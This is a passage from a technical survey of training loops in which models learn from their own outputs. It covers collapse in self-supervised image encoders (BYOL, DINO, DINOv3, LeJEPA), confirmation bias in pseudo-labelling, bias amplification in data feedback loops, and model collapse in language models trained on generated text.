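The bracket is at least 1.5 for every p, so shrinking w always reduces the loss, and w goes to zero. The stop-gradient prevents this because training can no longer lower the loss by making the target smaller. Tian and colleagues proved that both removals lead to collapse in the linear model, under a technical condition on the weights.

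They also included *weight decay*, the common practice of shrinking all weights a little at every step. If the predictor and the network learn at the same rate, weight decay gradually makes w and p equal in size. From then on, p changes at the rate

p² · (1 − 2p) − ηp,

where η is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.08, this rate is zero at p = 0, p = 0.1 and p = 0.4. A predictor that starts below 0.1 shrinks to zero, and one that starts anywhere above 0.1 ends at 0.4. With η above 0.125, every start leads to collapse.

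In this model, training avoids collapse only if it starts far enough from the collapsed state. That state is a stable fixed point here, whereas Grill and colleagues had guessed that it was unstable, at least with an ideal predictor. Where the loop ends depends on where it began, so it does not settle in the strict sense.

A real encoder has many features, and in Tian and colleagues' experiments some grew while others shrank to nothing. In the formula, with the same decay, a feature with little noise (σ² = 0.25) ends with p at about 0.71, while one with a lot of noise (σ² = 4) vanishes from any starting value. This suggests that the encoder keeps whatever the crops and colour changes leave intact. The choice of alterations is therefore a kind of outside signal, since people picked changes that leave the subject of a photograph recognisable. When Grill and colleagues used only random crops,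 BYOL's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 59.4%.

A linear model in which each image is a single number could easily be wrong about deep networks, but it led to a method that worked. Tian and colleagues calculated a linear predictor directly from the statistics of its input vectors instead of training it. This gave 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

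### Centring and sharpening in DINO

*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) offers another explanation, which is that part of SimSiam's training signal counteracts the component that all output vectors share. DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), subtracts such a component explicitly and needs no predictor. Its student network learns to match a teacher network, which is again a moving average of the student. Both networks output scores for a large number of categories that nobody has defined, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

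These outputs can collapse so that every image gets the same category, or so that every image gets equal probabilities for all categories. DINO counters the first kind of collapse by *centring*, which subtracts a running average over images from the teacher's scores. If there are three categories and every image gets the scores 3, 0 and 0, the first category has a probability of 91%. After centring, the scores are all 0 and each category has a probability of one third.

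*Sharpening* counters the second by moving probability towards the categories the teacher already favours. DINO divides the scores by a small number, the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. If an image has centred scores of 0.1, 0 and 0, the first category gets 36% without this division. Dividing by a temperature of 0.04 raises that to 86%. Identical outputs would still produce equal probabilities, but a slight difference between two images' outputs now produces a large difference between their targets.

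Sharpening alone would let one output category dominate. *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) reports a training run on 100 ImageNet categories without centring, in which the shared component grew rapidly and the outputs collapsed. With both sharpening and centring, the teacher stays more accurate than the student throughout training, so the student can keep learning from it.

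### Damage that the loss did not prevent

An encoder that avoids collapse can still get worse in other ways. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach up to 6.7 billion parameters and about 1.7 billion curated web images, plus some standard datasets. Its network divides an image into small square patches and outputs one vector for the whole image and one for each patch. Training combined DINO's loss for whole images with a loss from a related method, iBOT, in which the student receives an image with some patches hidden and must match the teacher's outputs for those patches.

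Image classification accuracy kept rising over a million training steps, but segmentation, the task of labelling each part of an image, got worse after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, a patch's vector resembled those of related patches nearby. By 600,000 steps, it also resembled those of many irrelevant patches elsewhere in the image. The patch vectors had also become more similar to the whole-image vector, so they carried less information about their own location. Siméoni and colleagues saw such declines in long runs of models with more than about 300 million parameters.

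The remedy, *Gram anchoring*, ties the student to an earlier checkpoint of its own teacher. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches, and the *Gram matrix* lists the similarity between every pair of patches. The additional loss is the sum of squared differences between the student's matrix and the checkpoint's. If a patch of dog and a patch of grass had a similarity of 0.1 in the checkpoint and now have 0.5, the difference adds to the loss. The patch vectors can still all rotate together without increasing this loss, because their similarities don't change, so the encoder can continue to learn.

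Siméoni and colleagues switched this loss on only after a million steps, and the patch vectors improved within the next 10,000. The table shows results for one segmentation benchmark (percent overlap with the correct regions), depth estimation, and ImageNet classification.

| Version | Segmentation | Depth error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchoring | 50.3 | 0.307 | 88.2% |
| Checkpoint from step 200,000 | 53.6 | 0.285 | 88.0% |
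| Same checkpoint, shown images at double resolution | 55.7 | 0.281 | 88.0% |

A checkpoint from step 100,000 worked about as well, but one from step 1,000,000 gave worse results because its patch similarities had already deteriorated. The anchor preserves something the model once had and adds no knowledge from outside the loop, so someone has to notice the decline (here with labelled segmentation data) and choose a checkpoint from before it.

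Some evidence suggests that the moving teacher caused the problem. When Siméoni and colleagues trained smaller models to match the finished large one, which no longer changed, the problem did not appear and they needed no anchoring. But the largest of these students had 0.8 billion parameters, and the problem is less severe in smaller models anyway, so their size may also explain the result.

Other developers have since adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, also uses a checkpoint from step 200,000. But the benefits seem to vary. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a version anchored to a DINO checkpoint. In a medium-sized model, the anchor made it much easier to match points across different views. In a larger one, it mainly preserved information about how patches look.

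### Forbidding collapse outright

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) regard slow teachers, stop-gradients and predictors as tricks, and replace them with an explicit constraint. Their encoder still produces its own targets, because one term in the loss pulls each view's vector towards the average vector of the large views of the same image. A second term pushes the distribution of vectors across images towards a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. They proved that, for a given total variance, this shape minimises certain errors of later classifiers when nobody knows the task in advance.

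Checking a distribution in hundreds of dimensions takes a lot of computation, so the method draws about a thousand random directions per step and checks the vectors' positions along each one. For a batch of positions z, it computes the average of e^(itz) at several values of t and compares it with the value for a bell curve, which is 0.61 at t = 1. If all images have the same output, the average has size 1 whatever that output is, so the method always penalizes a collapsed encoder. Two distributions that agree along every direction are identical, and drawing new directions at each step covers the space over time.

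With this term, Balestriero and LeCun could remove the teacher and the predictor without causing collapse, though a slowly averaged teacher still helped some models slightly. The method worked without modification on about 50 network architectures, and its loss fell smoothly in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Unlike SimSiam's loss, which was lowest when the encoder was useless, LeJEPA's loss tracked accuracy on later tasks, with a rank correlation of about 85%.

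However, LeJEPA applies this constraint only to the output of a small final network, the *projector*, which users throw away after training. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *λ-JEPA*, point out that a projector can hide a partial collapse in the part that users keep. For example, if that part outputs only vectors of the form (x, 0), a projector can turn them into (x, |x|), which varies in two directions instead of one. They found that the vectors from LeJEPA's retained part varied in few directions. Their method, λ-JEPA, also penalises the retained part, and the penalty grows steeply as the variation in any direction approaches zero.

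The methods were compared on ImageNet after 100 epochs of training, with a small model (about 21 million parameters) and a medium one (86 million). "Transfer" is the average accuracy on eight other datasets.

| Method | Small, ImageNet | Small, transfer | Medium, ImageNet | Medium, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 62.5% | 68.7% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| λ-JEPA | 69.7% | 77.6% | 74.2% | 80.9% |
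| DINO | 70.0% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| iBOT | 70.9% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 80.7% |

The original LeJEPA clearly trailed DINO and iBOT, the two methods with slow teachers, and the extra penalty closed most of the gap. After 400 epochs, the medium λ-JEPA model reached 76.0% on ImageNet, below DINO's 77.2% and iBOT's 78.5%, although Demirel and colleagues had not retuned it for the longer run.

Results on other measures favour the explicit constraint more. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) scored how well single output coordinates tracked factors such as an object's shape or colour. LeJEPA beat DINO and iBOT, trained on the same images, on 12 of 13 factors. The scores used the constrained projector outputs for LeJEPA and principal components for the others, which may have favoured LeJEPA. *LeVJEPA* (2026) applies the constraint to video and comes within a few points of DINOv2, DINOv3's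 predecessor, on ImageNet at equal compute. It is far better at recognising motion, but DINOv2 was trained on single frames, which show no motion.

None of these comparisons comes near the size at which DINOv3's patch vectors deteriorated. DINOv3 scores 88% on ImageNet and a large LeJEPA model scores 79%, but DINOv3 trained on about a thousand times as many images, so the gap is weak evidence about which way of preventing collapse is better. The strongest large-scale results still come from the slow teacher with an added anchor. It is also unclear whether the explicit constraint can keep patch vectors from deteriorating. Demirel and colleagues applied their penalty only to whole-image vectors from large crops, and training became unstable when they tried to include small crops.

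Some new designs keep the teacher for this reason. In *PhiJEPA*, Yamada and Tsai (2026) argue that matching whole views does not by itself teach an encoder to predict a hidden part of an image. They use a slowly updated teacher, a stop-gradient and two predictors in a row. In one simulated task, a planner must push an object whose image is blurred and partly covered. Filling in the covered patches with the first predictor raised the success rate from 33% to 65%.

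## Classifiers retrained on labels they assigned

An image encoder can train without labels because its output vectors need no particular meaning. A classifier has to name what a picture shows, so at least some of its labels must come from people. *Pseudo-labelling*, also called self-training, stretches a few human labels over a large collection of images:

1. Train a classifier, the *teacher*, on the images that people have labelled.
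2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its most probable category for each.
3. Keep only the labels to which it gave a probability above some threshold.
4. Train a new classifier, the *student*, on the human labels and the remaining pseudo-labels together.
5. Make the student the new teacher and go back to step 2.

The practice of retraining a classifier on labels it assigned dates from the 1960s. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), Xie, Luong and colleagues at Google applied it to the labelled ImageNet photographs and 300 million unlabelled ones. They trained a teacher network on the labelled photographs, used it to label the others, and then trained a student network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets. They kept images that the teacher labelled with confidence above 0.3, a low threshold, and evened out the number per category.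 The final architecture reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on human labels alone. Three successive students scored 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%, so most of the gain came in the first round.

In *FixMatch*, Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) had the network label images continuously within a single training run. The network labels a slightly shifted or flipped copy of an image. If the top category's probability is at least 0.95, the network trains to give a heavily distorted copy the same label. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy with 250 human labels and 88.6% with 40. Plain pseudo-labelling reached about 50% with 250 labels.

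When people label so few images, the choice of images strongly affects accuracy. FixMatch scored between 49% and 85% when given one random labeled image per category. Its median accuracy was 78% with ten especially typical images and 10%, no better than guessing, with ten unusual ones.

### Confirmation bias

Suppose a teacher assigns a 60% probability of "dog" to a photograph of a cat. If that clears the threshold, the pseudo-label is "dog", and the remaining 40% uncertainty is discarded. After training on that label, the student may assign "dog" a 90% probability for the same photograph, and a higher probability than before for similar cats. More of those cats then clear the threshold with the wrong label. Training on them reinforces the original error, and the unlabelled data has no true labels to correct it.

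Researchers call this *confirmation bias*. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels, and reports that a network became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training.

A developer can preserve the model's uncertainty by using *soft* labels, here 60% dog and 40% cat. But a network already fits its own current probabilities perfectly, so soft labels alone do not correct them. This is the loop with a = 0 and b = 1, in which every error is a fixed point. Arazo and colleagues combined soft labels with a loss term that pushed each image's probability towards one category. With 500 human labels on CIFAR-10, their basic version misclassified 52% of the images. Training on the 500 labels alone, in a slightly different set-up, gave an error of 44%, so adding the unlabelled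 images had apparently increased the error. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the bias gets worse with fewer human labels, and that most of the overfitting probably happens early in training.

### Thresholds, noise and human labels

A confidence threshold excludes an image from training until the network assigns its label a high enough probability. Sohn and colleagues found that a low threshold reduced FixMatch's accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, even though it allowed more images to be used. But a threshold cannot filter out wrong labels that the network is confident in, because it relies on the network's own probabilities.

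Xie and colleagues used noise to make the student's task harder than the teacher's. They distorted the student's images and randomly switched off parts of its network, while the teacher labelled clean images with its full network. The student therefore couldn't just copy the teacher, and had to learn features that survive the distortions. In a test with a smaller network, training on human labels gave 84.0% accuracy. Adding 130 million pseudo-labelled images raised this to 85.1% with noise, but only to 84.3% without it. With 1.3 million such images and no noise, the student scored 83.2%, just below its teacher's 83.3%.

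Noise can also prevent outright collapse. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy distortions with mild ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. As with BYOL, the choice of distortions acts as a kind of outside signal.

Arazo and colleagues used a different kind of noise, called *mixup*. It blends two images, say 70% of a cat with 30% of a ship, and blends their labels in the same proportion. This discourages the model from assigning extreme probabilities, including to wrong answers.

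They also put at least 16 human-labelled images in every training batch. With 500 labels, a batch of 100 images would otherwise contain only about one, and the network would supply nearly all its own targets. The table gives the resulting error rates on CIFAR-10.

| Version | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 human labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
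| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The extra human labels made little difference in the right-hand column, where an ordinary batch already contained eight or nine. Raising the minimum to 64 increased the error with 500 labels from 13.7% to 19.4%, presumably because the network saw the same few images too often.

### Labels that return through the web

In the cases so far, the developer chose which pseudo-labels entered the training set, but nobody makes that choice when users post a model's labels online and a later model trains on them. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied this case in *Data Feedback Loops*, with a photo-tagging model as an example. Some users write their own tags, others accept the model's, and the next version trains on both.

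In Taori and Hashimoto's formal setting, the first model trains only on human labels. Each round adds m new examples labeled by humans and k labeled by the current model, and the developer trains a new model on all the data collected so far. The kinds of photographs stay the same across rounds, and only their labels change. They call an average of the labels, such as the share that are "nurse", the *bias*, and its distance from the human average the *bias amplification*.

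Suppose a set of images all look alike to the model, but 60% belong to class A and 40% to class B. The first model trains on 900 human labels, and each round adds 300 human labels and 600 from the model. Even a model that has learned the proportions perfectly must turn them into labels, which is commonly done in one of two ways.

The classifier can *sample*, labelling a random 60% of the images A. Each new batch then contains on average 180 + 360 = 540 A's out of 900, and the share stays at 60%. If it instead always picks the more likely class, it labels all 600 images A, and the batch contains 780 A's, or 87%. The share of A's in the whole dataset then rises from 60% to 73% after one round and 78% after two, and approaches 87% as the first 900 labels become a negligible part of the dataset. It goes no higher because the human-labelled third of each batch keeps adding B's.

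Picking the likelier class is still more accurate, since it is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% for sampling (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who looks only at accuracy will therefore choose the rule that distorts the data. Rewarding reasoning models for matching the majority of their own answers similarly pushes them towards the likelier answer.

The class that is more common in the initial labels can be the less common one overall. If the first model has only 25 labels, there is a 15% chance that most of them are B's. The model then labels everything B, so the only A's come from human labels. These A's make up 20% of each batch, and the dataset moves towards that share. Human labels would have to make up more than five sixths of each batch to bring A back above half of the dataset. A sampling model would recover from the same start, but slowly. If people supply a third of the labels,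 the sampling model's error halves each time the dataset grows eightfold.

### Why bias amplification can stay bounded

The theorem of Taori and Hashimoto applies to training methods that are *consistently calibrated*. This means that, on average, the model's labels differ in bias from the data it trained on by at most δ, however someone had labelled those data. The condition concerns averages over many images, so a model can satisfy it and still mislabel individual images. The theorem states that the bias amplification of every later model is at most

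(m + k)/m · δ.

The number of rounds does not appear in the bound because the new human labels limit how much bias can accumulate. Let e be the bias amplification in the dataset, and n the dataset's size after the latest round. The m new human labels reduce e by the fraction m/n. The k new model labels carry over the bias of the old dataset and add at most δ to it, which raises e by at most kδ/n. If e reaches kδ/m, the reduction is (m/n) · (kδ/m) = kδ/n, which cancels the largest possible increase. Since e starts at zero, it can never exceed kδ/m. The latest model may add another δ, which gives the bound. The proof assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset gets larger and that each training set is a fresh sample from the current mixture.

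Suppose the share of images a model labels A is always two percentage points higher than the share in its training data. In the example, where k is twice m, the dataset settles at 64% A's and the model at 66%. The model's share is then 6 points too high, which equals the bound of 3 × 2. The fraction of each batch that the model labels, two thirds, acts as the feedback strength b. If the human labels stopped, b would be 1 and the two-point errors would keep adding up, raising the share of A's by about 4.6 points for every tenfold growth of the dataset, until it reached 100%.

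If a model always picks the more likely class, δ can be as large as 50 points, because a class with just over half of the training labels can receive 100% of the labels the model assigns. The bound is then 150 points, which is too large to rule anything out.

### Experiments on images and text

Taori and Hashimoto first ran the loop on synthetic images in CIFAR-10's ten categories, with half of the images showing dogs. They began with 50,000 human-labelled images (the dataset's original labels served as the human labels) and added 5,000 per round for 90 rounds. When the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share it called dogs rose by only 0.8 points and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it labelled half, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4 points. Accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset was growing.

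This stability is surprising because an image classifier picks the most likely category. Taori and Hashimoto explain it with a conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal about networks trained until they fit every training label. When such a network cannot reliably tell certain images apart, it tends to label them in the same proportions as the training data. Roughly, each ambiguous image gets the label of the training image it happens to resemble most, which has much the same effect as sampling.

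The second experiment used photographs of activities such as cooking. The model had to name the activity and describe who was doing it. In the categories that Taori and Hashimoto examined, 70% of the human labels were female. The first model already predicted female 90% of the time, so δ was about 20 points and the bound could not rule out a rise to 100%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female 97% of the time when it supplied four fifths of the new labels, and 95% when it supplied half. In categories where most people were men, the model increasingly predicted male. The overall gender balance could therefore have changed less than the balance within each activity.

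In the text experiment, GPT-2 small, an early language model, was trained to complete sentences from web pages, and 80% of each round's new completions came from the model. One version used *nucleus sampling*, which draws each next word at random from the most likely candidates, here those that together have 90% of the probability. The other used *beam search*, which looks for the most probable whole completion. Repetitive outputs contained many quotation marks, so the experiment tracked how many appeared. Over 13 rounds, the average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

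The beam-search result exceeded the bound that Taori and Hashimoto had calculated, but this does not refute the theorem because they had estimated δ from the first model's error. The true δ must cover every possible way of labelling the data and can be larger.

An automatic classifier rated 23% of the original completions toxic, but only 14.5% of the first models' completions. The loop left that share unchanged with sampling but lowered it to 11.5% with beam search. The same process that multiplied the quotation marks had also enlarged the models' deviation from the original toxicity rate, a change most people would welcome.

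The conjecture about image classifiers suggested overfitting the language model on purpose, so that beam search would behave more like sampling. Training with five times as many passes through the data cut the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, which supports the conjecture. But the model also became far worse at predicting new text, and the share of its five-token sequences that also appeared in the training data rose from 11% to 25%, which makes overfitting less appealing as a remedy.

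### Refitting without new human labels

The bound requires fresh human labels in every round. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analyzed self-training without them in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of p input variables. The first model trains on n noisy human labels. In each later round, the current model labels n fresh inputs, and a new model trains on those labels alone.

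They assume that p is larger than n, so many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and the method chooses the smallest. The n examples reveal the old weights only along n directions, and the new model sets the rest to zero. Each refit therefore throws away part of the old model. Errors from the noisy first labels point in all directions, so they shrink quickly. A real signal lasts longer if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot. If the variance in that direction is s, each fit keeps on average the fraction

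s/(s + τ), where τ = p/n − 1.

With twice as many variables as examples, τ is 1. A signal with s = 25 then keeps 96% of its strength each round, while one with s = 1 keeps half and has only 3% left after five rounds. The fraction kept each round acts as b in a loop with no outside signal, so even the strong signal eventually disappears. Language models trained on their predecessors' text lose rare phrases in a similar way.

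Refitting can help before that point. If the strong signal's weight and the label noise both have size 1, the formulas of Wu and colleagues give an average squared error of 1.07 for the first model. The error falls to 0.62 after two refits because the noise shrinks faster than the signal, then rises to 1.18 after five. They found a similar curve with a deep network on CIFAR-10 when they deliberately corrupted 40% of the initial labels. The error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% in two rounds, then rose to 45.0% after four. With 80% corrupted, the error was still falling when the experiment ended, so the best time to stop depends on how bad the first labels are. For the linear case, Wu and colleagues give a way to estimate that time from the original human-labelled data.

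Forgetting does more damage when a later step makes a yes-or-no choice. Researchers with thousands of variables often *screen* them, fitting a model only to the few that correlate best with the labels. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies screening on labels from the same kind of repeated refitting. If the p variables are uncorrelated and each fit uses r examples, the expected gap in correlation between relevant and irrelevant variables is multiplied by r/p each round. When r/p is one half, the gap falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds, but the sampling error in the correlations remains.

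If the pseudo-labels contain no added noise, the selection eventually becomes no better than a random draw. If five of 4,000 variables are relevant, a random draw of 100 would include all five less than once in a hundred million tries. Later training cannot repair this because the final model is not given the missing variables. Correlated variables can make the selection even worse by reversing the ranking, and a larger screening sample then makes the wrong choice more certain.

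Zhang and Chen compared two remedies. The first is to include a fixed fraction of real labels in every round. The expected gap then never falls to zero, and with half the labels real it levels off at half its original size, though a small screening sample may still fail to detect it. The second is to keep all earlier data. With uncorrelated variables, the expected gap then levels off at r/p of its original size instead of shrinking by that factor every round, and the growing sample makes it easier to detect. But only the first batch has real labels, so if that batch happened to rank an irrelevant variable too high, the error can become entrenched.

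They tested both remedies on a genetic dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 variables, using three screening methods. When each round's labels replaced the last, the selected variables moved away from those selected using real labels. Predictions became worse even when the final model was trained on real labels. Both remedies reduced these effects. Accumulating data gave the lowest error among models trained on the recycled labels, but it preserved the original choice of variables less reliably with one screening method.

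## Language models trained on text written by earlier models

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word. The target is the token that actually comes next, so if an earlier model wrote the text, that model generated the targets. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have put a great deal of model-written text on the web, where developers collect much of their training data.

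*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to the risk of *model collapse*, its term for the degeneration of successive models that train on their predecessors' output. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

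### Nine generations of a small model

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model the articles in 64-token passages, and it generated a continuation of each, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process up to generation 9.

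They tested every generation on real Wikipedia text and measured its *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. When later generations trained on none of the original articles, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28. In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and for ten passes instead of five. Performance then got only slightly worse.

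A perplexity of 28 is still far better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before training on any wikitext2 articles, so the last generation had kept much of what the first one learned, but its writing could still be bad. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about architecture, while the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with different coloured tails.

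The method used to generate the text may account for part of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which had also increased the number of quotation marks in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. But repetition was not the whole problem, since perplexity doubled when Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases.

### How sampling loses rare words

Rare words can disappear even if a model samples faithfully. Suppose a model only counts how often each word occurs and then draws 100 words at random in those proportions. A word with a probability of 1% has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of never being drawn. If it isn't drawn, the next model, which counts words in this sample, gives it a probability of zero, so the word can never return.

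If the word does appear, it may come up once, twice or three times, and the next generation starts from that new share. Its average share over many runs stays at 1%, but in each generation it may fall to zero. Shumailov and colleagues show that such a loop always ends with a single word taking up the whole distribution. In 1% of runs, that is the word that started at 1%.

With more data, a phrase must be rarer to be at risk of disappearing. In a corpus of a trillion words, a phrase expected to occur once still has a 37% chance of being missing, while one expected to occur ten times has a 0.005% chance. Neural networks lose fewer phrases than a model that only counts words, because they give some probability to phrases absent from their training data. But they can also give unlikely text too much probability. Later generations of OPT-125m produced more text that was highly probable under the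 first model, and also more text that the first model would almost never have produced.

A bell curve loses variety in a similar way. Suppose a model describes people's heights by a mean and a variance. In each generation, it draws 100 heights from its curve and refits the curve by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the curve that makes those heights most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the heights from their own mean. Because that mean is fitted to the same heights, the distances come out slightly too small, and the new variance is on average 99% of the previous generation's. After 100 generations, the average variance is 0.99^100 of the original, again about 37%. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance, because a few runs with large variances pull up the average.

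Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem using a corrected formula, which divides by 99 instead of 100 and so removes the average shrinkage. The variance still goes to zero with probability 1 because it changes by random percentages, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original value. A typical run has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations.

All of these losses come from finite samples. Hardt notes that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next model equals the distribution of its training text. If all that text comes from its predecessor, the two models are identical, as in the loop with a = 0 and b = 1. A chain of language models therefore gets worse only if samples are limited, the fit is imperfect, or the method of generating text, such as beam search, changes the model's probabilities.

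### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In the experiment without original articles, each new dataset replaced the last. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that this is unrealistic, because old text stays on the web when new text appears. Training sets have also grown, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 2 trillion for the second and 15 trillion for the third.

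In one experiment, researchers trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model then wrote as many stories as the original set contained. In one version, these stories replaced the previous training set, and in the other they were added to it. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, which is the logarithm of the perplexity.

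| Model | 1st generation | 4th, data added | 4th, data replaced | 10th, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

When text written by earlier models replaced the original stories in the training set, GPT-2's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 in ten generations. When the models wrote at a low temperature, which makes likely words even more likely, perplexity reached about 19,000. Even the low-temperature text did no damage when the original stories stayed in the training set.

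The models with added data improved slightly, probably because a larger training set also meant more training steps. To check whether size explained everything, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but let the artificial dataset grow as fast as the accumulated one. The fourth-generation loss was then 2.18, between the other two results, so keeping the old stories mattered as well as having more of them. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories in the first place. What protected the models was a fixed supply of text from outside the loop, whoever wrote it.)

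Accumulation protected other kinds of models less evenly. The error stayed roughly constant over eight generations for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. It still rose for a model that generates faces, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces remained varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories became uncommon. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph that showed them.

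### Where π²/6 comes from

Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that accumulation keeps the error bounded in linear regression. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, get the same constant in the simpler problem of estimating an average. The first batch of data is real, and its average differs from the true average by a random error with variance 1. Every later batch comes from a model centred on the current estimate, and its average differs from that estimate by a new random error, also with variance 1.

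If each batch replaces the last, every round adds a full new error to the estimate, and the expected squared error after n rounds is n.

If the batches accumulate, the batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the pool. All the earlier data already average to the current estimate, so the new error moves the estimate by only 1/i of its size and adds 1/i² to the expected squared error. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

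which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacement gives an error of 100 and accumulation gives 1.63. If each round replaces the data with a generated set as large as the accumulated pool, round i adds 1/i, and the total after 100 rounds is 5.2. It keeps growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

A bounded error need not be small. Amin and colleagues point out that 99 rounds of generated data made the accumulated estimate worse, since an estimate from the first batch alone would have an error of 1. A hundred batches of real data would have reduced the error to 0.01. Accumulation limits the harm from generated text, but the loop gains no new information about the truth unless real data keep arriving.

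### What fresh text adds

Hardt's work on stable signals gives conditions under which a steady supply of real text removes an initial error completely. If a share λ of each round's training text comes from the latest model and the rest is new, real text, then λ is the feedback strength b, and after t rounds the error is λ^t times its original size. Even if the model generates 90% of the text, the error halves about every seven rounds.

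The error still goes to zero if the share of fresh text declines slowly enough that the shares add up to infinity. For example, if the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of the original. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16, at least half of the original error always remains.

This calculation assumes that old text disappears from the training set. If developers keep everything, and every round adds r units of real text and g units from the current model, the error shrinks roughly as

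t^(−r/(r+g)).

With 90% generated text, the exponent is −0.1, and halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Correction is this slow because the pool retains the text in which earlier models repeated the initial error, and each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. Accumulation dampens the random errors that caused the collapse in the replacement experiments, but it also slows the correction of an initial error. If all the text is generated (r = 0), the exponent is zero and the error stays.

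Hardt assumes unlimited data in each round, but the results for finite samples are similar. Amin and colleagues found that if no more than half of each new batch is generated, the squared error of an estimated average after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t, as it would with real data alone, though it may be a few times larger. Above one half, it falls as the square of Hardt's rate. When 90% of each batch is generated, halving the squared error takes about 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many.

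Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, extended this to a wide class of generative models. They proved that generated text slows learning only if the share of real data is smaller than the exponent at which the model would learn from clean data. If a model's error falls as n^(−0.25) with n clean examples, up to three quarters of each batch can be generated without changing the rate, and a model that learns more slowly can tolerate a larger generated share. They also showed that if the real data have a constant bias, the loop converges to the biased distribution because it has no other source of information.

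These guarantees depend on models that reproduce the proportions in their training data, a form of calibration. A rule that always follows the majority can keep making the same mistake. Amin and colleagues proved this for a classifier that only has to find the right cut-off on a line. Once more than half of the new labels come from the model, choosing the cut-off with the fewest errors on the pooled data may never reach the right one, because most labels between the model's cut-off and the right one repeat the model's mistake. Other algorithms reach the right cut-off at any level of contamination, but Amin and colleagues did not address how much computation these need.

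### A theorem that seems to contradict this

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that mixing in real data generally does not prevent collapse unless the synthetic share of the training set shrinks towards zero. Giving synthetic examples less weight does not help either, unless the weighting eventually removes nearly all of them. They also find that larger models generally degrade more when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data.

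The two sides make different assumptions about where the synthetic data come from. *Strong Model Collapse* defines synthetic data as any data whose distribution deviates from the real one, and mixing them with real data does not reduce that deviation. Suppose the true average is 10, and 10% of the data come from a source centred on 12. The estimate approaches 10.2, however much data the developer collects. In Hardt's loop, the new model then becomes the source, so the next round mixes in data centred on 10.2 and gives 10.02, and the round after that gives 10.002. Hardt's formula also leaves an error of 0.2 after one round. The error then shrinks towards zero only because the source of the synthetic data improves along with the model.

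Either assumption can fit the web. Text from old models stays online with the same errors, as *Strong Model Collapse* assumes, while the newest text comes from models that have learned from more data.

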